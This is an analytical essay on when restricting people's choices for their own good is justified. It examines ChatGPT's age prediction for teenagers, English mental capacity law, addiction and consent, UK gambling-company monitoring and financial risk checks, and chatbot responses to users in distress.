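OpenAI has published no error rates for its age prediction, either for adults it restricts or minors it misses. It says on its help page that the system is "not perfect". Robbie Torney, who leads AI assessments at Common Sense Media, made the same complaint to Engadget when ChatGPT for Teens launched.

The only available error rate is second-hand. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the system at times mistook about 12 per cent of minors for adults. On the article's estimate of 100 million underage users a week, that would be 12 million people. The rate may since have changed, and the summary includes no rate for adults mistaken for minors.

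The missing figure matters because OpenAI claims more than a billion weekly users for ChatGPT. If 100 million are minors, about 900 million are adults, and each percentage point of error among adults would put 9 million of them in the restricted version. If the system caught 88 million minors and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of adults, about 9 per cent of flagged users would be adults. If it wrongly flagged 5 per cent, about a third would be, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell which error rate is closer to the truth.

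The Youth AI Safety Institute tested for the opposite error, treating a minor as an adult. Its testers used several accounts registered to 19-year-olds and posed as young adolescents for seven days. They sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 new chats, both during and after school hours. The prompts were about locker combinations, puberty, summer camps, middle-school homework and needing their parents to drive them places. Some testers told ChatGPT that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this in its replies, but none of the accounts moved into the restricted version.

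This is good evidence that a teenager who registers as an adult can stay in the adult version for at least a week. It is weaker evidence about the system as a whole. A handful of accounts is too few to establish an error rate, all of them were in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the users were adults imitating children. OpenAI says its model uses patterns over time, and a week may be too short for those patterns to appear. Still, a user's statement that she is 13 is better evidence of her age than the times of day she is active. If she had given that age at sign-up, OpenAI would have restricted her immediately.

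OpenAI could ask users who type "I'm 13" for proof of age instead of restricting them all, since adults also type this when they write fiction, quote their children or joke. Nobody asked the testers for proof. It is also unclear how the result fits with the policy of restricting users when in doubt, because the evidence of age on these accounts conflicted, which seems a clear case of doubt, and the adult version stayed on.

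The harm of treating a minor as an adult depends on what the adult version contains. OpenAI has been planning an adult mode with erotic text chats, and its wellbeing advisers unanimously opposed the plan in January 2026. In early March the company postponed it indefinitely. Torney told Engadget that one reason reported at the time was that the age system was not identifying enough teenagers.

If OpenAI does loosen its restrictions for adults, a 14-year-old whom the system mistakes for an adult will be exposed to more. The sensible response would be to lower the threshold for restricting accounts, but this would flag more adults by mistake. Although OpenAI presents age prediction as a way to "treat adults like adults", giving adults more freedom may therefore mean that more of them have to prove their age to use it.

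The child-safety experts who have commented are mostly worried about teenagers whom the system misses or fails to protect. Josh Golin, who runs the campaign group Fairplay, objected that nothing holds OpenAI accountable, and that its earlier limits on talk of suicide, violence and drugs either did not work or eroded over time. Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, support separate experiences for minors in principle but ask for evidence that this one works. These are strong criticisms, but even if OpenAI fixed every problem they identify, it would still restrict some 17-year-olds who can make their own decisions.

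### One rule from 13 to 17

Judged by the four questions from the video service, ChatGPT for Teens follows the status approach almost entirely. A stated or predicted age triggers the restriction, which covers the whole account and lasts until the user turns 18 or OpenAI changes the prediction. Proof of age lifts it, but the help pages describe no way for teenagers to lift it by showing that they understand a request and its risks.

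Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told the Associated Press that the company wanted to "treat teens like teens", without talking down to them. She said this meant meeting them at the right developmental stage (Ortutay, 2026, *Meet OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn't talk about sex or suicide*).

ChatGPT does not seem to distinguish younger teenagers from older ones. The Youth AI Safety Institute ran the same sets of prompts on accounts registered to 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds, and found no detectable differences in language, complexity or the topics ChatGPT would discuss. The Institute did not calculate how well its raters agreed, so it may have missed small differences. But any adjustment for a four-year age difference ought to be large enough to notice.

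Turning 18 can therefore change a user's account more than the previous four years did. If she has verified her date of birth, the account's restrictions end on her birthday and, according to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*, she gains full control of her settings. If a user hasn't verified his date of birth, the restrictions depend on his predicted age, so he may be restricted for months after his birthday or unrestricted for months before it.

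Parents may provide a partial exception. The parental controls include a setting for sensitive content, and a mother who knows that her son can cope with more may be able to relax it. That would be the closest thing in the system to a judgement about an individual teenager. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT for Teens*, parents cannot read their children's conversations, so she would have to rely on what she already knows about him.

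A parent and a teenager must both agree to link their accounts, and the teenager can end the link at any time. Golin thinks the overwhelming majority of parents never use parental controls, partly because companies make them hard to find. Most teenagers with restricted accounts therefore probably keep OpenAI's default settings, without anyone judging whether those settings suit the individual teenager.

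### Excluding minors altogether

The Youth AI Safety Institute wants a stricter rule. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. The Institute wants OpenAI to turn off teenagers' access until independent testing confirms that the safety features work, and to treat as underage anyone it has not verified to be an adult. The Institute discloses in the assessment that some of its funding comes from the industry, including companies whose products it evaluates, and says that it has complete editorial independence.

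The main argument for exclusion is that a restricted version can mislead parents. A father who hears that his daughter has the teenage version may stop checking what she does with it. If the protections often fail, she might be less safe than if there were none and he knew it. Exclusion would also remove the need to decide, topic by topic, what a 15-year-old should be allowed to discuss.

A full exclusion, however, would take much more away from teenagers. In the Institute's own census, 40 per cent of 9- to 17-year-olds mentioned using ChatGPT. They would lose algebra help along with violent role play, although nobody thinks that a 16-year-old is unable to decide to ask about algebra. The present rule closes only certain topics to her because of her category, whereas an exclusion would close the whole service.

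The Institute's proposal would also burden adults. If nobody counted as an adult without verification, hundreds of millions of people would have to send a selfie or a document to keep using a service they already use. At present, an adult wrongly flagged as a minor loses access to some topics until she verifies her age. Under the proposal, any unverified adult would lose access to the whole service, even if she had never been flagged.

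Excluding minors is easiest to defend as a temporary measure against a defective product. When a manufacturer withdraws a car seat that fails in crashes, nobody takes this as a judgement on the children who sat in it. The Institute's demand is mostly of this kind, since the exclusion would end once the safety features passed independent tests. But if OpenAI continued to exclude minors after that because they were minors, it would be imposing a broader status rule than its current one.

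### How the law treats the same teenagers

English law sets a fixed age for voting, but in medicine it considers ability at much younger ages. In *Gillick* (1985), a mother challenged government guidance that sometimes allowed doctors to give contraceptive advice and treatment to girls under 16 without their parents' consent. The House of Lords upheld the guidance and held that a child under 16 can consent to treatment if she has enough understanding and intelligence to grasp fully what is proposed.

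The functional test in the Mental Capacity Act applies from age 16. So a girl of 15 has to convince a doctor that she understands, while a girl of 17 is presumed able to decide.

The United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child also treats capacity as a matter of degree. It generally defines children as people under 18, but it calls for parents to guide them in line with their "evolving capacities" and for their views to be given weight according to their age and maturity. The Convention binds states and does not regulate how companies design chatbots. Still, a product that treats 13- and 17-year-olds alike is hard to reconcile with the idea of evolving capacities.

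*Gillick* does not show that OpenAI's limits are wrong. The girl in that case needs treatment that only a doctor can give, and the doctor asks her questions and knows something of her history. A 15-year-old who wants a romantic role play does not need it in the same way, and nobody is there to assess him. The comparison is closer when a teenager wants information for a real decision about her health. If the dieting limit stopped a 16-year-old with diabetes from learning how to eat safely, it would block the understanding that the law requires of her. The Institute's findings on puberty suggest that ChatGPT is not usually that restrictive.

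### Self-control and the case for an age line

OpenAI justifies its limits by citing "known teen differences in risk perception, impulse control, peer influence, and emotional regulation". Of these, only risk perception is much like understanding. The other three concern whether people act on what they understand, and they are the best defence of an age cutoff.

A hypothetical 16-year-old boy has seen videos of people choking themselves until they faint. At home, he can explain that the challenge cuts off oxygen to the brain, that people have died, and that he would be stupid to try it. An examiner using the MacCAT-T would probably give him full marks for understanding and reasoning. On Saturday night, with three friends filming, he does it anyway. The interview measured his ability accurately at the time, but his decision to try the challenge came later and under pressure.

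A service that relied on tests of understanding would have given this boy whatever he asked for. A harder test would not help, because his problem was not ignorance. An age limit protects him without the service having to predict when something will go wrong, and it spares him from proving his emotional stability to a chatbot.

Adults also do foolish things in front of their friends. The law does not take decisions away from an impulsive man of 40 unless an impairment leaves him unable to use or weigh what he knows, so poor self-control alone cannot be a sufficient reason to restrict someone. A further reason to restrict minors is that their weakness is probably temporary. A limit of a year or two may preserve choices for the adult a minor will soon become, whereas a limit on the man of 40 could last for the rest of his life.

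This supports some limit for minors but does not explain why it should be 18. OpenAI's statement gives neither the size of the differences nor the age at which they disappear. If self-control keeps maturing into the twenties, as many developmental psychologists believe, the argument also covers a 20-year-old student. The limit is then set at 18 mostly because people legally become adults at that age and documents can prove they have reached it.

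A more serious difficulty is that the argument covers only some of what the restricted version limits. It fits viral challenges well, since they involve peers, excitement and a quick decision. It may also fit romantic role play, if a lonely teenager finds it hard to stop. But suppose a 17-year-old is writing about the Battle of the Somme for a history course and asks for a frank description of what shellfire did to the men. She is working at a desk and has a week to think about it. Peer pressure and impulse don't explain why she cannot choose to read it.

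Developmental psychologists often distinguish calm decisions like hers from decisions made under emotion or social pressure, and many think the ability to make calm ones matures earlier. If they are right, the evidence that supports limiting the challenge video also counts against limiting the history essay. If OpenAI relies on teenagers' impulsiveness to limit the video, it must also take their reasoning into account when deciding whether to limit the essay.

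The company could reply that graphic violence upsets young people however well they reason about it. That may be true, and it is roughly why cinemas have age ratings. But this argument is about harm, and it would apply even to a teenager who had chosen carefully. The company would then have to show that the descriptions harm a typical 17-year-old, which is a different question from whether she can decide to read them.

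A rule based on the argument about self-control would be narrower. It would keep the firm limit on dangerous challenges for everyone under 18, but let older teenagers open some of the other topics after a delay. If a 17-year-old asked for franker historical material on Monday and still wanted it on Tuesday, the request would probably not be an impulse. The delay would not prove that she understood the request, but this argument rests on doubts about her self-control, not her understanding.

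Keeping the limits narrow also has a practical benefit, because every topic that OpenAI closes to teenagers gives them another reason to register as adults. The Institute's accounts stayed in the adult version for a week after their users had said they were 13. A 17-year-old who lies about her age to finish her history essay also loses the limit on the challenge videos.

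## People with addictions: gambling checks and the question of ability

The law does not take a decision away from adults merely because they have poor self-control, but addiction may be an exception. A heroin user may be able to explain exactly what the drug is doing to her and still take it. If she could not have done otherwise, she arguably cannot decide about heroin, however well she understands it. Philosophers have debated this mainly in connection with medical research. In Great Britain, the same question arises when a gambling company's software flags a customer, although the company rarely has to answer it.

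### Can a heroin user consent to heroin?

Some researchers have studied prescribed heroin as a treatment for heroin dependence, and participants must give informed consent. Henden's *Heroin Addiction and Voluntary Choice* reports the philosopher Louis Charland's argument that researchers should not presume heroin users competent to consent. A person consents to an offer only if she is able to refuse it, and on Charland's view, heroin addiction by nature involves losing the ability to resist the desire for heroin. Because the researchers are offering heroin, a user may be unable to refuse, so her signature does not show that she chose to take part.

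This argument covers only one kind of decision, so it does not imply that a heroin user cannot choose a flat or agree to dental treatment. But for that kind of decision it reverses the presumption of capacity for everyone with the diagnosis, so it starts as a status approach even if some of them can then prove their competence.

In *Addiction and Autonomy* (2006), Foddy and Savulescu reject almost every step of the argument. They begin by arguing that users are likely to be sober when they approach researchers, and so capable of rational thought. Someone could be sober and still unable to resist, but they argue that an outside force makes a choice non-autonomous only if it is irresistible, and that heroin is not. They see the desire for heroin as a strong but ordinary appetite, which does not compromise consent. They also deny that wanting to do something harmful is evidence of compulsive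 thought, the familiar objection to inferring incapacity from outcomes. They conclude that a sober heroin user is competent, and that anyone who wants to restrict her has to argue from harm and paternalism.

The premise about irresistible forces is the easiest to dispute. If a man gives in to his craving on 49 evenings out of 50, the craving is not irresistible, but it would be odd to say that he is as able to decide as someone without one. *Addiction, Autonomy, and Informed Consent* (2015) takes a more plausible middle position. It argues that addiction does impair autonomy, so denying that it causes compulsion is not an adequate defence, but that the impairment arises only in certain circumstances. A researcher could then learn little from a diagnosis about whether a particular volunteer could consent on a given morning. *Providing free heroin to addicts participating in research* (2015)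 reaches a similar practical conclusion, that researchers should decide case by case because some users can consent voluntarily and others cannot.

An ordinary capacity assessment may not be enough to tell whether a person with an addiction is choosing autonomously. *From Opioid Overdose to LVAD Refusals* (Smith, Smolenski and colleagues, 2024) discusses patients who refuse further care after doctors have used naloxone to revive them from an overdose. Marshall and three co-authors had argued that such a patient may seem to meet the standard criteria for capacity and still not be refusing autonomously. That is possible, particularly as naloxone can bring on sudden withdrawal. But a doctor who thinks the refusal is a mistake could use the same argument to discount any assessment that the patient passes.

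Savulescu (2010), in *The Fiction of Affliction in Addiction*, also applies his view to gambling. He argues that gambling, heroin and sugar all involve the brain's reward system, and that poor self-control is part of being human, not a disease. The point about sobriety applies less well to gambling, where the nearest equivalent to being sober is being away from the game. Volunteers for a heroin trial can meet the researchers when sober, but gambling software may flag a customer mid-session, while he is trying to win back his losses and there is most reason to doubt his ability to decide.

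### Alcohol dependence in the Court of Protection

PB was a 52-year-old man whose long history of serious alcohol misuse had damaged his brain. He also had a diagnosis of dissocial personality disorder. After he became homeless, the London borough of Tower Hamlets housed him in supported living. 39 Essex Chambers' *London Borough of Tower Hamlets v PB* (2020) describes a care package designed to keep him away from alcohol, and he could not leave the building without an escort. The council argued that he lacked the capacity to make decisions about his residence and care.

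The man's diagnoses and conduct seemed to support the council. Wares, writing for Local Government Lawyer, describes a trial period in which the man's carers regularly let him drink limited amounts. He sometimes went out, came back drunk and abused them.

Mr Justice Hayden nevertheless found that PB had capacity. *Misguided paternalism has no place in the Court of Protection* reports that he emphasised the presumption of capacity. *London Borough of Tower Hamlets v PB* (2020) reproduces his guidance to assessors that the bar "should never be set unnecessarily high". He added that a professional's instinct to do what is best for someone should never influence the criteria for assessing that person's capacity. Otherwise, a council could define the decision so that only a man who agreed to stop drinking would count as able to make it.

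PB was deciding where to live and what care to accept, not whether to drink, so the case does not directly answer Charland's argument. But the care package was meant to keep him from alcohol, so his decision was at least partly about alcohol. The judge had a diagnosis and a record of bad outcomes, but neither settled whether PB was able to make the decision.

Harrop-Griffiths (2020), in *Alcohol and capacity*, notes that the case also raised the question of whether alcohol dependence itself counts as an impairment of the mind or brain under the Mental Capacity Act. The answer may have mattered little for PB, who also had brain damage. But a gambler with no other condition could not fail the English test, however strong his craving, if his addiction did not count as an impairment.

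### What gambling companies monitor

British gambling companies screen their customers because the regulator requires it. Under the Gambling Commission's *Remote customer interaction* rule, a condition of most online licences, a company must monitor customers for signs of harm from the moment they open an account. It has to use at least seven kinds of indicator:

- the amount a customer spends
- patterns of spending
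- time spent gambling
- gambling behaviour
- contact that the customer starts
- use of tools for managing gambling, such as deposit limits
- account indicators, such as frequent changes of payment method

The company must match its response to the number and level of the indicators, from tailored action at lower levels to a step at the top that may include closing the account. If it finds strong indicators, it must stop sending the customer marketing and new bonus offers and have an automated process that acts promptly. Staff must then review how the automation worked in that customer's case, and the customer must have a chance to contest the decision. These safeguards resemble those in Article 22 of the GDPR, but the customer does not first have to show that the decision affected him significantly.

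Only some of these actions override the customer's choice. When the company stops sending him free bets, it changes its own conduct, and he can still place any bet he likes. Setting a deposit limit he did not ask for or closing his account overrides his choice.

Each company defines its own "strong" indicators, so the same gambling could lead to a restriction on one site and nothing on another. The Commission sets a rough minimum for how many customers a company contacts by telling it to compare the number with published rates of problem gambling. The Rio Times' *How a UK Casino Licence Changes the Rules*, a sponsored article, cites a Commission survey of 20,775 adults in which 2.4 per cent had a problem gambling score of 8 or more. At that rate, a company with a million customers would have to contact at least 24,000 of them. Meeting the minimum doesn't show that a company chose the right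 customers, because it could pick 24,000 at random and only about 576 would have such a score. No company could defend choosing at random, though, since the Commission also requires companies to evaluate whether their approach works.

A real classifier would do much better than chance, but with a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent, say, only about 28 per cent of its flags would be right. That figure is invented, and it assumes that the company knows which customers gambling has harmed. To train and test a classifier, the company needs a label for harm, such as a questionnaire score or a customer's later request to be shut out. Questionnaires depend on honest answers. Requests to be shut out come from people who noticed a problem and acted on it, so a classifier trained on them may be worst at recognising customers who never do. Either label would measure harm, not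 the ability to decide, and a person who is able to decide can still choose something harmful.

The rules mostly reflect this. They tell companies to reduce harm, the sort of reason Foddy and Savulescu think a restriction needs. But the Gambling Commission's *Customer interaction guidance for remote gambling licensees* (2022) sometimes moves from harm to ability. It defines a customer in a vulnerable situation as someone whose circumstances make him "especially susceptible to detriment", and warns that such customers may be significantly less able to understand the risks of gambling. Its list of relevant factors includes addiction, bereavement, caring responsibilities and poor literacy, which have very different effects on what a person can understand.

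Companies do not have to screen everyone for these factors, but they should act on what they know. If a customer mentions ill health, one suggested response is to end the relationship, "particularly in the case of brain injury" or of medication that increases risk-taking. PB had a brain injury, and a judge who examined his ability found that he could decide where to live. Gambling is a different decision, which he might have been unable to make. But a betting company that followed the suggestion could close his account on learning of the injury, without finding out whether he could make that decision.

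### Checks on customers' finances

Companies also check some customers' finances. *Financial vulnerability checks* (Webster and Sutcliffe, 2026) describes the simpler check, which became compulsory in August 2024 and uses only public records, such as bankruptcy orders and court judgments for unpaid debts. The second check, the financial risk assessment, will use data from credit reference agencies on defaults, arrears and debt management plans. After a pilot, the Commission decided in July 2026 to introduce these assessments in stages, starting with the largest companies.

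A customer's net deposits trigger both checks. Net deposits are deposits minus withdrawals, so they roughly measure the customer's losses. *Financial risk assessments update* (Rhodes, 2026) gives the thresholds for the new assessments.

| Check | Customers aged 25 or over | Customers under 25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Financial vulnerability check, in force | £150 in 30 days | £150 in 30 days |
| Financial risk assessment, first stage | Over £5,000 in 24 hours | Over £2,500 in 24 hours |
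| Financial risk assessment, final stage | Over £1,000 in 24 hours or £3,000 in 90 days | Over £750 in 24 hours or £2,000 in 90 days |

*Gambling Commission Forms Financial Risk Check Groups* (Tupikova, 2026) reported in November that the first stage of the plans still had no start date. The Commission expected to confirm the timeline at the end of the year.

InterGame's *Gambling Commission claims more financial risk check success* puts the pilot's second stage at 860,000 accounts and about 1.7 million checks. The Commission's main result is that 97 per cent of assessments were "frictionless", meaning the customer did not have to do anything. The Commission expects to assess fewer than 3 per cent of accounts, so only about one account in a thousand would need an assessment that could not be frictionless.

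But the 97 per cent figure measures how often an agency could return a result without troubling the customer, not how often the result was accurate. The Gambling Commission also counts a customer as showing no financial risk if he has a "thin file", meaning that the agency can identify him but has little information about him, none of it adverse. This is sensible for someone who has never borrowed, but it would also pass someone who was losing money borrowed from his family.

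The companies' trade body, the Betting and Gaming Council, has also attacked the figure. In the Racing Post's *Call for 'clear answers' on whether affordability checks work* (2026), the Council's chief executive, Grainne Hurst, called it misleading because it leaves out what happens to customers after a flag. The Council also says that the agencies gave inconsistent results. This objection is fair, even though the Council has an interest in the checks failing because its members earn a lot from high-spending customers. Rhodes replies that when agencies differ, it is most likely because one has underestimated a customer's difficulties or updated its records at a different time. If so, the inconsistency would mostly lead companies to miss people in difficulty, though a slow update could also leave a flag on someone who had recovered.

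Hurst also argued that restricting a flagged customer amounts to judging what he can afford. Rhodes (2026), in *Financial risk assessments pilot*, had denied that the assessments are affordability checks, since they do not look at income, and said that the thresholds are not caps on spending. Rhodes is right about the check itself, since a customer who crosses a threshold can continue to gamble. But Hurst's argument holds if the company then imposes a deposit limit on a customer in arrears, because it has decided that he should not be free to lose more.

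Using losses only to trigger a check is better than restricting everyone who loses a lot. In the pilot, high-spending customers were two to four times as likely as comparable people to have a debt management plan. If 1 per cent of comparable people had one, 2 to 4 per cent of the high spenders would, and a rule based on spending alone would restrict at least 96 customers without a plan for every 4 with one. Credit data gives the company a reason to treat these two groups differently.

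However, neither the trigger nor the data is evidence about a customer's ability to decide. Someone who has missed his mortgage payments may know exactly what he is risking and why. A rich man who has wanted to stop for years and cannot may lose £50,000 without an adverse entry on his credit file. Financial risk assessments lean toward the outcome approach, since companies start with what a customer has lost and then look for other signs that he cannot afford the loss. Companies do not have to make this check if his losses stay below the threshold, even if he is unable to decide.

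The company's response makes a large difference. The Commission suggests reducing marketing or helping the customer set a deposit limit, and has warned companies against closing accounts in every case. Experience with the simpler check shows why that warning was needed. Webster and Sutcliffe report that companies ran the check on an average of 7 per cent of active accounts in the first three months, when the threshold was still £500. Some had automated their response to a county court judgment, which can be for a small or disputed bill. Webster and Sutcliffe reminded them that they need not stop an account over a single judgment, and suggested a deposit limit instead, perhaps a temporary one while staff looked into the debt.

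### A lower stake for young adults

Online slot players in Great Britain have been limited to £5 a spin since April 2025, and those aged 18 to 24 have been limited to £2 since May 2025. The £5 limit is an ordinary product restriction because it applies to everyone, but the £2 limit is a status rule for adults, to whom the presumption of capacity applies in full. According to The Rio Times, the government set the lower limit because young adults had the highest average problem gambling score of any age group. The Commission's guidance attributes their vulnerability to biological, situational and environmental factors, including limited experience of gambling.

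Here the government has extended the argument from self-control beyond the age of 18. A careful 23-year-old who plays slots twice a year has the same limit as a friend who plays every night, and nothing she can show the company will change it.

On the other hand, the rule involves no prediction. Companies must verify a customer's age before accepting a bet, so they should not mistake a 30-year-old for a 20-year-old, as an age classifier might. The burden is also light, because a young player who wants to stake £4 can spin twice at £2. The rule slows her losses without preventing them. It also doesn't mark her out as an addict, since it applies to millions of people under 25. That is less insulting than being doubted by a company because of her own behaviour.

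The four questions used earlier for the video service separate these restrictions as follows.

| Question | £2 stake limit | Financial risk assessment | Behavioural monitoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What triggers the restriction? | Being aged 18 to 24 | High net deposits, then signs of debt | Indicators of harm that the company has chosen |
| How many decisions does it cover? | Stakes over £2 on online slots | Those the company decides to limit | From bonus offers to the whole account |
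| How long does it last? | Until the player turns 25 | Until the company is satisfied about the risk | Until the company is satisfied about the risk |
| What evidence lifts it? | None, except a corrected date of birth | Probably evidence that the debt is wrong, settled or minor | Evidence that the company misread the behaviour |

The stake limit is purely a status rule. The financial assessment starts from outcomes but also depends partly on status, since a 24-year-old reaches the threshold sooner than a 25-year-old. Behavioural monitoring is harder to classify. A company that objects to the size of the losses is judging outcomes, but if it treats the losses and late-night gambling as symptoms and concludes that the customer is a problem gambler, it is predicting that he belongs to a category. None of the three requires a company to find out whether the customer can understand and weigh his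 next bet.

### Choosing the restriction in advance

In self-exclusion, a gambler asks a company to refuse his bets for a fixed period, and the company does so even if he later changes his mind. Suppose a man loses his rent money in January and excludes himself for six months. In April he wants to put £10 on the Grand National, and the company refuses the bet.

He decided in January that he should not have the final say in April, and he chose what the restriction would cover and how long it would last. When the company blocks his choice in April for his own good, this looks like an override, but the company has not judged him unable to choose or predicted that he belongs to any category.

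Both sides of the argument about heroin can accept his January decision. Foddy and Savulescu would say he was able to make it because he was a sober adult. Charland worried that a craving produces the consent, but a craving to gamble can hardly explain a request to stop. Self-exclusion fits the middle position best, because it lets a person protect himself, while he has control, against a time when he expects to lose it.

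It is less clear why the decision should bind him if he has control in April too. In English law, by contrast, an adult's advance refusal of medical treatment under the Mental Capacity Act takes effect only if he later lacks capacity, and he can withdraw it at any time while he has capacity. If self-exclusion worked like that, the company would have to let him bet on the Grand National unless it could show that he was unable to decide.

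There are good reasons for the difference. The company cannot easily tell a casual bet from the start of a relapse, and the man knew this when he excluded himself. If it let him back whenever he sounded reasonable, it would let him back at many of the moments he was worried about. He also gives up much less than a patient who cannot change his mind about surgery, and his exclusion ends in July. It is therefore better understood as a promise he asked the company to enforce than as a finding about his ability in April. It still overrides what he wants that day, but he authorised this in advance.

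That defence depends on whether the choice was really his. London Loves Business' *UK casino bonuses nine months into the 10x wagering cap* (2026) reports that online customers now get a prompt to set a financial limit before they deposit, and someone who picks £200 a month has bound himself in a milder way. Under the Commission's guidance, however, companies are to ensure that suitable tools are selected "by the customer or on behalf of the customer". A £200 limit the company selects may protect him equally well, but it is an override he never authorised. The same would be true in practice if staff told a flagged customer to exclude himself or lose his account for good.

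A company can also treat a customer's self-control as evidence of a gambling problem. Companies have to monitor seven indicators, including the use of gambling management tools, so a customer who sets a limit because he is careful may look more like a problem gambler than one who sets none. If a customer excludes himself for six months and the company continues to refuse his bets afterwards because of that exclusion, the restriction no longer rests on his choice. The company would be treating a decision he was able to make as proof that he belongs to a category of people who cannot make such decisions.

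## People in distress: detection and intervention by chatbots

Acute distress may pass overnight, unlike a gambling addiction, which can last for years. But distress can affect a person's ability to decide while it lasts, and Lord Donaldson included shock and fatigue among the temporary conditions that can rebut the presumption of capacity.

Suppose a woman opens a chatbot at two in the morning and asks for help writing a letter of resignation. Her partner has left her, and she has hardly slept for two nights. A classifier flags her as distressed. If the company restricts her account for a month because distressed people should not make big decisions, it is taking a status approach. If it declines to write the letter because resigning would be a mistake, it is taking an outcome approach. Under a functional approach, it would treat the flag as evidence that she may be unable to weigh this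 decision tonight. The chatbot would then ask what she plans to live on and whether she wants to reread the draft after some sleep.

The approaches are harder to separate when a user writes that she wants to die. She is stating a choice, but her message is also evidence of her state of mind when she made it. A chatbot that responds with a helpline number could be reacting to the choice or to the state of mind.

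### Depression and the ability to decide

Severe depression can leave someone unable to make certain decisions, but the diagnosis alone does not show that it has. A severely depressed man can often repeat accurately what his doctor told him. He may agree that a drug helps most people with his symptoms and still be certain that it cannot help him, because he thinks he does not deserve to recover. In a MacCAT-T interview, he would probably score well for understanding and badly for appreciation. He might still be able to make other decisions, such as which train to catch.

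However, pessimism is not always a symptom. If the man has tried four drugs without success, he has good reason to doubt the fifth. An examiner can find this out by asking why he expects the treatment to fail, but a classifier given only the words "nothing will help me" cannot distinguish reasonable doubt from a symptom.

Depression can also make people agree too readily. A patient who no longer cares what happens to him may accept a dangerous operation without weighing the risks, and a service that screens for alarming choices would miss him.

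### Acting before there is time to assess

Doctors sometimes have to act before they can assess a patient. English law lets them operate without consent on an unconscious man who is bleeding heavily, for example. In Re F, Lord Goff said that the surgeon should do no more than is reasonably required before the patient regains consciousness, and that an emergency does not justify treatment the doctors know he refused while he was capable.

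A similar argument supports keeping a conscious patient alive for a few hours while doctors find out whether he is capable of deciding. If he is, he can still make his choice after the delay, but if they let him die and he was incapable, nobody can correct the mistake.

A user who writes that she has taken an overdose and is getting drowsy is close to the hospital case. The chatbot has strong evidence of danger and should urge her to call an ambulance without first testing her reasoning. Most conversations about distress are less urgent, and the user is awake and typing, so the chatbot can usually ask her a question as quickly as it can show her a warning. The emergency exception therefore justifies less for a chatbot than for a surgeon.

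An emergency can justify intervention only while it lasts. It may justify interrupting a conversation tonight, but not restricting the user's account next week without new evidence. This justification does not apply to the woman's letter of resignation. Leaving her job may harm her, but she can sleep before sending the letter, and a chatbot can suggest this while leaving the decision to her.

### What OpenAI has measured

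OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the share of ChatGPT users who show signs of distress in a given week. The last column below applies these estimates to about 800 million weekly users, the total reported in TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025).

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
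| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap because some users show more than one sign. For suicide, the share of users covers explicit indicators of planning or intent, while the share of messages includes implicit indicators and suicidal thoughts.

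OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, to define these conversations and the responses it wants, and reviewed its definitions with outside experts. The first category is a set of symptoms, close to a diagnosis. The second mostly concerns what a user intends to do. The third depends partly on consequences, because it covers exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. None of the categories measures whether the user can make a particular decision.

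The company warns that small differences in measurement can change these figures significantly. It also says it has to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of the real cases. If 0.15 per cent were the share of users its system flagged for suicidal planning, then with a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, about two-thirds of those flags would be wrong.

OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 of its models' responses in serious mental health situations, and they agreed 71 to 77 per cent of the time on whether a response was desirable. Some of this agreement would arise by chance, which kappa corrects for. If the experts approved of half the responses, kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54, well below the 0.76 that Raymont and her colleagues found for judgements of capacity on medical wards. If they approved of 80 per cent, kappa would be below 0.3.

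More importantly, the experts were judging ChatGPT's replies. Two psychiatrists could agree that a reply was kind and sensible while disagreeing about whether the user was psychotic. So the figure does not show how reliably anyone can identify a distressed user from a conversation, let alone one who is unable to make a decision.

### What ChatGPT does after detecting distress

Much of a chatbot's response to distress does not restrict the user, who can ignore it and carry on. ChatGPT may show a crisis helpline, suggest a break after a long session, or encourage the user to talk to a friend or a doctor. OpenAI gives the example of a frightened user who believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. The model's reply includes a statement that no outside force can do this, exercises to calm him, and a question about what frightens him most.

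OpenAI reports that its automated tests rated 92 per cent of the updated GPT-5 model's responses in more than 1,000 mental health conversations as compliant with its policies, compared with 27 per cent for the previous version. The company built the tests from unusually hard cases, so the scores do not describe ordinary use. They also measure compliance with policies that could call for intervention at the wrong times.

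OpenAI has also moved sensitive conversations to models it considers safer. When a user has chosen a particular model, this overrides her choice for her own good. The override is minor if it ends with the conversation, but it would be more serious if OpenAI sent all her later requests to a more cautious model because of a single conversation in which she was distressed.

ChatGPT's refusal to give anyone instructions for suicide is an ordinary product restriction, but a refusal can still matter to someone who came for support. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang and Qian (2026) surveyed 53 people and interviewed 16, drawing on mental health professionals and people who use chatbots for support. They describe a refusal as an experience that begins with the user's expectations and continues through the wording, any referral to other help, and what the user does next. On this view, a company cannot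 judge a refusal only by checking that the chatbot followed its policy, because a user who closes the app after being refused may or may not call a helpline.

Since May 2026, adults have been able to ask ChatGPT to alert someone they trust. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the user nominates another adult, who has a week to accept. If an automated system detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify her contact and suggests ways she could start the conversation herself. Trained staff then review the case, and OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short message, without extracts from the chat, saying that self-harm came up and encouraging him to check on her. Parents can also receive alerts about a teenager's linked account.

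Naming a contact to be alerted in a crisis resembles self-exclusion from gambling, because the user decides in advance what should happen. But a gambler has to wait for his exclusion to end, whereas the user can remove her contact at any time. She also still makes her own decisions after an alert, though she loses some privacy on terms she accepted beforehand.

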